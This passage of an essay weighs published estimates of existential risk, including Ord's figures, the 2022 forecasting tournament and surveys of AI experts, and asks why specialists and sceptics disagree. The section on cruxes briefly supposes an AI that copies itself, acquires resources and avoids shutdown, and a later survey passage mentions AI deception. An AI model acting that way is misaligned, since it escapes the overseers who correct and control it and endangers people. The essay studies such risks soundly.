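In the first case, each worse outcome adds more than the one before, so the total grows without limit as the table continues, while in the second it settles at about 1.1. Weitzman showed that limited data alone can produce the first case. When scientists have limited data about how much the climate could vary, they are uncertain about the spread of outcomes as well as the average, and that uncertainty turns a bell curve into one with a fat tail. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then infinite, and society should apparently give up almost everything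 to provide it.

Weitzman avoided an infinite expected loss by assuming a minimum level of consumption, linked to the value people place on survival. The result then depends heavily on where an economist sets that minimum, which nobody knows how to measure. He took this as a warning against confident cost-benefit analyses that leave out unlikely but catastrophic outcomes.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He pointed out that, by the same reasoning, society should spend without limit to prevent the tiniest chance of a killer asteroid. Robert Pindyck argued that if the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. These are good objections to the infinite result,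 but it is still a mistake to consider only the most likely amount of warming, because the damage can be concentrated in less likely outcomes.

Society also faces more than one potential catastrophe. Ian Martin and Pindyck showed in 2015 that even if preventing each one would be worth the money on its own, preventing them all may not be, because paying to prevent one leaves people poorer and changes the value of preventing the others. A government may therefore believe ten estimates of catastrophic risk and be right to act on only six.

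### Which published estimates are small enough to ignore

Few of the estimates that people argue about are small enough for Monton's argument to apply. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave rough estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The table compares some of these estimates, and a 1999 safety limit for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, with the two thresholds.

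| Estimate | Probability | Below Buffon's 1 in 10,000? | Below Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, advanced AI | 1 in 10 | No | No |
| Ord, nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | No | No |
| Ord, supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | No (equal) | No |
| Ord, asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million | Yes | No |
| Ord, exploding star | 1 in 1 billion | Yes | No |
| Collider creating strange matter, per year | Less than 2 in 1 billion | Yes | Not shown |

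Ord's figures are personal judgments, and his 10% estimate for AI could be far too high. But it would have to be 200 trillion times too high for the actual risk to fall below Monton's threshold. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is negligible needs to argue that the estimate is wrong, because the Pascal's mugging objection doesn't apply to a probability of 10%, or even 0.1%.

The argument is more relevant to asteroids, exploding stars and colliders, if one accepts a threshold like Buffon's. Even for these risks, the chance that the calculation is wrong could raise a tiny estimate above the threshold, especially if the threshold is as low as Monton's.

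The probability that one person's action will make a difference can also be small. A donor might accept a 10% risk but expect her gift to reduce it by only one in a billion. She could reasonably prefer a charity with more certain results, and under Buffon's rule she would ignore the effect altogether. This reasoning doesn't apply to the minister, because her programme would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, which is a one-in-twenty chance of preventing the pandemic.

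## Do specialists in extinction risk set their estimates too low or too high?

Ord's 10% for AI is one philosopher's judgment. If people who study extinction overrate the danger, governments are right to discount their warnings, but if the specialists underrate it, even a government that accepts every published figure will do too little. The largest attempt to compare specialists with other careful forecasters took place in 2022.

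### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with one of the tournament's organisers, the economist Ezra Karger. Participants first made their forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, which the organisers later merged into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage but had to explain them, and they wrote more than five million words.

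The organisers gave cash prizes to people whose comments their team-mates found most useful. They also set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. Such rewards don't work for forecasts about 2100, because hardly anyone cares about winning $10 in 78 years. On those questions, participants gave their own estimates without a reward, then earned money for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

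The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined, and Karger gives the figures for individual hazards. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
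| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | almost the same | 1 |

The two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural dangers, which have a long record, but disagreed about dangers that people create. The figures for each hazard come from specialists in that hazard, and there were only about ten nuclear specialists.

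In 2023 the economist Matt Clancy modelled whether faster science does more good than harm, given that it may create new dangers. His results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

### What the accuracy results can and cannot settle

By mid-2025 the organisers could score the first 38 questions, and both groups had underestimated progress in AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had given to the actual outcome. For the score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, superforecasters had given 9.3% and experts 21.4%. The figures were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, 20.1% and 43.5% for a test of reading long passages, and 2.3% and 8.6% for gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. All four results came from rapid progress in language models, so the errors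 are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The results therefore give little reason to trust one group over the other, except perhaps on the speed of AI progress.

Forecasters who misjudged AI's abilities haven't necessarily misjudged the risk of extinction, because extinction also depends on other things. Powerful AI must arrive, it must act against people or be used against them, nobody must stop it, and it must succeed in killing everyone. A forecaster who gives these four steps probabilities of 50%, 10%, 50% and 10% puts the risk at 0.25%. If she learns that powerful AI is certain to arrive, her estimate doubles to 0.5%, which is still only a sixth of the AI experts' 3%. An expert could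 also have forecast every benchmark correctly and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about the probability of the last step.

The superforecasters said they would more than quadruple their estimate of extinction from AI if AI could fully replace human labour by 2070, or had transformed the economy as profoundly by then. Quadrupling their 0.38% estimate would give about 1.5%, half the experts' figure. Their poor record on benchmarks is therefore a reason to raise their estimate, but probably not to the experts' level. They also doubted that capable AI would change the world quickly. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 to 3%.

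### Why specialists might be too worried

A field can overestimate a risk without anyone in it being dishonest. Suppose 1,000 students read the same evidence about a hazard, and it supports a 2% chance of extinction. They make honest mistakes in both directions: 700 conclude 1%, 200 conclude 2% and 100 conclude 9%, for an average of 2%. If the 100 most worried students all make a career of the subject, and one in 20 of the others does, the field will have 145 members, and a journalist who surveys them will report an average estimate of 6.6%, more than three times what the evidence supports.

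But the journalist would get the same answers if the evidence supported 9% and only 100 of the students had understood it. Self-selection makes a field's worry weak evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

The tournament's 89 experts were probably more alike than one would expect of a group that size. Readers of the full report pointed out, in comments on the announcement, that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats preventing extinction as one of its main causes. Only 9% of the superforecasters had. Many of the experts may have learned the same arguments from the same circle of people, so their estimates should count for less than those of 89 people who had formed their opinions independently.

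Karger described self-selection among both experts and superforecasters. Experts who were more worried than those who took part may have stayed away because they preferred to spend their time reducing the risks. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and others may have felt the same way. If so, both groups' figures could be off, and the right answer need not lie between them.

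People who gave a high figure for AI also tended to give high figures for engineered diseases and nuclear war. A gloomy temperament would explain this, but so would a belief that AI will make the other two more dangerous, or that governments handle every kind of crisis badly. Karger thought it impossible to tell these explanations apart with the tournament's data. The agreement about natural extinction counts against a simple version of the temperament explanation, since gloomy people should also have overrated asteroids. It doesn't refute that explanation, because published estimates of asteroid impacts leave much less room for temperament than there is in forecasts about AI.

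### Percentages and odds

Some of the disagreement may come from how people put numbers on small probabilities rather than from different beliefs about the risks. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public the extinction questions, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. When the organisers showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their true odds and asked again, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

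The second answer isn't necessarily better. When the organisers removed the least likely events from the list, several people picked the lowest odds that remained. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" both times, without a particular number in mind. Karger also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

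Experts and superforecasters use probabilities more often, so the list might change their answers less, but nobody had tested it on them when Karger gave the interview. Measured in log odds, an effect half as strong would turn the experts' 3% into about 1 in 26,000, while one a thousand times weaker would hardly matter. Testing this would cost little and could change the published estimates more than any argument about AI has.

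### Funding and shared assumptions

Existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that its most influential approach combines the study of extinction with a moral outlook that values a vast technological future and that most people don't share. They also said this approach uses vague definitions and borrows too little from established risk assessment methods. Cremer later wrote that they had fallen out with colleagues over, among other things, whether publishing the paper would cost them and their institutions funding.

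If researchers expect to lose grants for doubting a high estimate, they may keep their doubts to themselves, and published figures will be too high. This would be the opposite of the error made by the specialist who wrote 1% because she couldn't defend 2%. Cremer's account is one person's testimony, but the incentive is plausible in a small field that depends on a few donors.

Shared assumptions could lead a field to overestimate the risk from AI and underestimate the risk from climate change, so the critique doesn't imply that every estimate is too high. Kemp was also the lead author of *Climate Endgame*, which argues that researchers neglect catastrophic warming.

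The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of essays called *Exaggerating the risks* that published estimates are too high. He examines the reasoning behind well-known figures, including Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and finds too little evidence for them. A disease that killed everyone would have to reach remote islands, isolated tribes and people in hiding, and would have to kill nearly everybody it infected. Thorstad thinks anyone who gives this a substantial probability should explain in detail how it could happen, and that the field's published explanations fall short.

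He also observes that estimates tend to be highest for the hazards that outsiders find hardest to check. Ord's figures fit this pattern, rising steeply from asteroids to nuclear war to AI. The tournament results fit it too, since experts and superforecasters disagreed most when there was no record to consult. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at only about 1 in 10,000, roughly 1/300 of Ord's figure, although his also covers collapses that leave survivors.

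The pattern has an innocent explanation too. New technologies have short records, and if they are also more dangerous than asteroids, the largest risks will be the hardest to check. Biologists also have good reason not to publish a detailed account of how to kill everyone. Thorstad is right that a reader can't verify such an estimate, but the same is true of a very low one.

People sometimes suspect that specialists inflate their figures to make their work seem more important, but another of Thorstad's arguments shows that this can backfire. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. If humanity survives this century, the future, including this century, is worth v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by r/10, so the gain is r/10 × v/r, or v/10. The work is therefore worth a tenth of the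 value of one century, whether r is 1% or 20%. To claim more, a specialist has to argue that the danger will later fall, as Ord does.

### Rewards for predicting an early disaster

A forecast that something could happen on any day can prove right next week, but it can't prove wrong until the deadline. Forecasters who prefer to be rewarded soon therefore have a reason to exaggerate. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show this with a simple model. Let p be a forecaster's honest estimate, q the probability that the event happens early, and r the extra value she places on an early reward. Under a common scoring rule, she does best by reporting

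G = (p + qr) / (1 + qr)

If p is 40%, q is 20% and r is 25%, she reports about 43%.

Hoga and Lehmann then looked for this bias on the forecasting website Metaculus. They compared 775 questions about events with a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as Ukraine cutting the land route between Russia and Crimea. The 202 forecasters were well calibrated on the fixed-date questions. On the others, they gave an average of about 79% to events with a 70% chance of happening, and about 36% to events with a 30% chance. The difference remained when Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared the same forecaster's answers on both types of question.

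This is good evidence that people exaggerate the chance that wars, epidemics and breakthroughs will happen soon, but much weaker evidence about extinction. Nobody could collect a reward for predicting the end of humanity, so a forecaster who cared only about rewards would put its probability at zero. Most of the forecasts were also for less than a year ahead. If impatience had been the main influence on forecasts of AI in the 2022 tournament, participants should have expected AI's achievements sooner than they came, but they expected them later.

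In a footnote, Hoga and Lehmann suggest that experts may also overestimate risks to protect themselves, because people punish an unexpected failure more harshly than a false alarm. They don't test this. It seems true of doctors and bridge inspectors, but NASA suffered for its ozone warning, and nobody would survive an extinction to blame the experts who failed to warn of it.

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

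Many AI experts may instead underestimate the danger because they have never studied it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how strongly they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different final goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, such as self-preservation.

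The respondents who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned, but that may be because the people who learn these terms already worry about AI. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so each group could attribute the other's view to ignorance.

The sample was also small and uneven. Only 10% of the people Field invited replied, fewer than a tenth of respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship. Even so, 42% of respondents agreed that human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about, which points towards underestimation because progress since then has made that a much weaker reason for calm.

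In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to study the arguments about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and that each side learned to summarise the other's case well. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%.

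Ignorance therefore doesn't explain why these sceptics gave such low figures. But people chosen because they disagree are likely to be harder to persuade, so ignorance might still explain the views of a busy engineer who has never thought about the subject. The selection of the worried participants was also a problem, because staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project and funds much work on AI risk, had recommended some of them, and others came through the effective altruism movement.

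### Disagreement about timing

The two sides in the 2023 project agreed on more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest, because much of their dispute was about when a catastrophe might happen. Both gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years.

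The two groups expected different things to happen after powerful AI arrived. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fate of large mammals, many of which died out after humans reached their continents. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise found that the two sides differ mainly about causes and forecasts, and less about moral values.

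The 2022 tournament defined advanced AI by a long list of abilities. Experts expected it by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060, according to Karger. Both dates may be too late, because both groups underestimated AI's progress up to 2025.

Faster AI progress challenges the sceptics' estimate more than the worried group's, but the effect is limited because the sceptics already expected powerful AI this century. Their low estimate depends mostly on their expectation that centuries would pass between powerful AI and AI that runs the world. That gap will look much too long if AI soon takes over AI research and progress then speeds up. But if the world still changes slowly after AI takes over the research, the sceptics will have been right to expect a long gap.

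### A survey with a low bar for catastrophe

Newer surveys can give much higher figures because they ask about catastrophic harm rather than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. Assuming organisations took no new precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 AI risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities such as skill at deception or designing weapons. Assuming practical precautions were in place, the estimates were still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

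"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina caused losses that large, and nobody counts it as a threat to humanity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, that experts may have been thinking of different kinds, and that the figures summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies. They add that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

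The combined estimates give another reason for caution. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 89%. The risks overlap, so the answers imply a lower total, but it is still hard to believe that most of the experts would have given a figure anywhere near that if asked for the total directly. The format may also have raised the numbers. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, so someone with no idea who split it equally would give the top level 20%.

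The survey is useful for ranking the risks, its main purpose, but it can't show whether the tournament's 3% estimate for extinction was too low.

### Which remedies have worked

Researchers have tried several ways to correct bias in either direction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because the stakes are extreme, feedback is slow, and short-run events that can stand in for long-run ones are hard to find. The table lists what the alternatives achieved.

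| Method | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four months of team debate | AI extinction by 2100 | Experts from 6% to 3%, superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.38% |
| Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration | AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Worried group from 25% to 20%, sceptics from 0.10% to 0.12% |
| Rewards for predicting superforecasters' answers | Accuracy on short-run questions | Better than no reward, about equal to rewards for accuracy |
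| Taking the median of many forecasts | Accuracy on short-run questions | About 1 standard deviation better than individuals |

The worried side changed its estimates more during debate, but the arguments may not have been the reason. Karger suggests that experts in the tournament may have been reacting to news of growing interest in AI safety. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In the 2023 project, three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Even if debate had brought everyone to 1%, that estimate could still have been wrong.

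Adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, produced a list of "cruxes", events that would change people's minds if they happened by 2030. For example, a participant who puts the risk at 25% might give an event a 20% chance of happening, and expect her estimate to fall to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. One of the best cruxes for both sides was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the other side's.

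Paying people to predict other people's answers is better supported by evidence. In a separate experiment, Karger and his colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. One group received no reward for its forecasts, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group. For questions about extinction, researchers can pay people for predicting others' answers now, without waiting until 2100.

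In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Those worried forecasters gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

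That is some evidence that the most worried participants were too worried, and probably the best evidence the tournament offers. But a person can misjudge colleagues and still be right about AI. Someone who believes the danger will come from systems far beyond today's would be expected to make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The method also has a weakness, because it rewards agreement with the chosen group. If all the superforecasters had missed something, a participant who saw it would have lost money by saying so.

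Taking the median makes short-run forecasts more accurate because individual errors partly cancel, but it can't remove an error that most forecasters share. The medians in the tournament still failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

More of the tournament's questions can be answered in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Researchers will also be able to check whether people whose eight-year forecasts were accurate differ about extinction from people whose two-year forecasts were accurate. For decisions that can't wait that long, Karger recommends doing the calculation with both groups' figures. A government doesn't need to know which group is right if a safety programme is worth its cost whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%.
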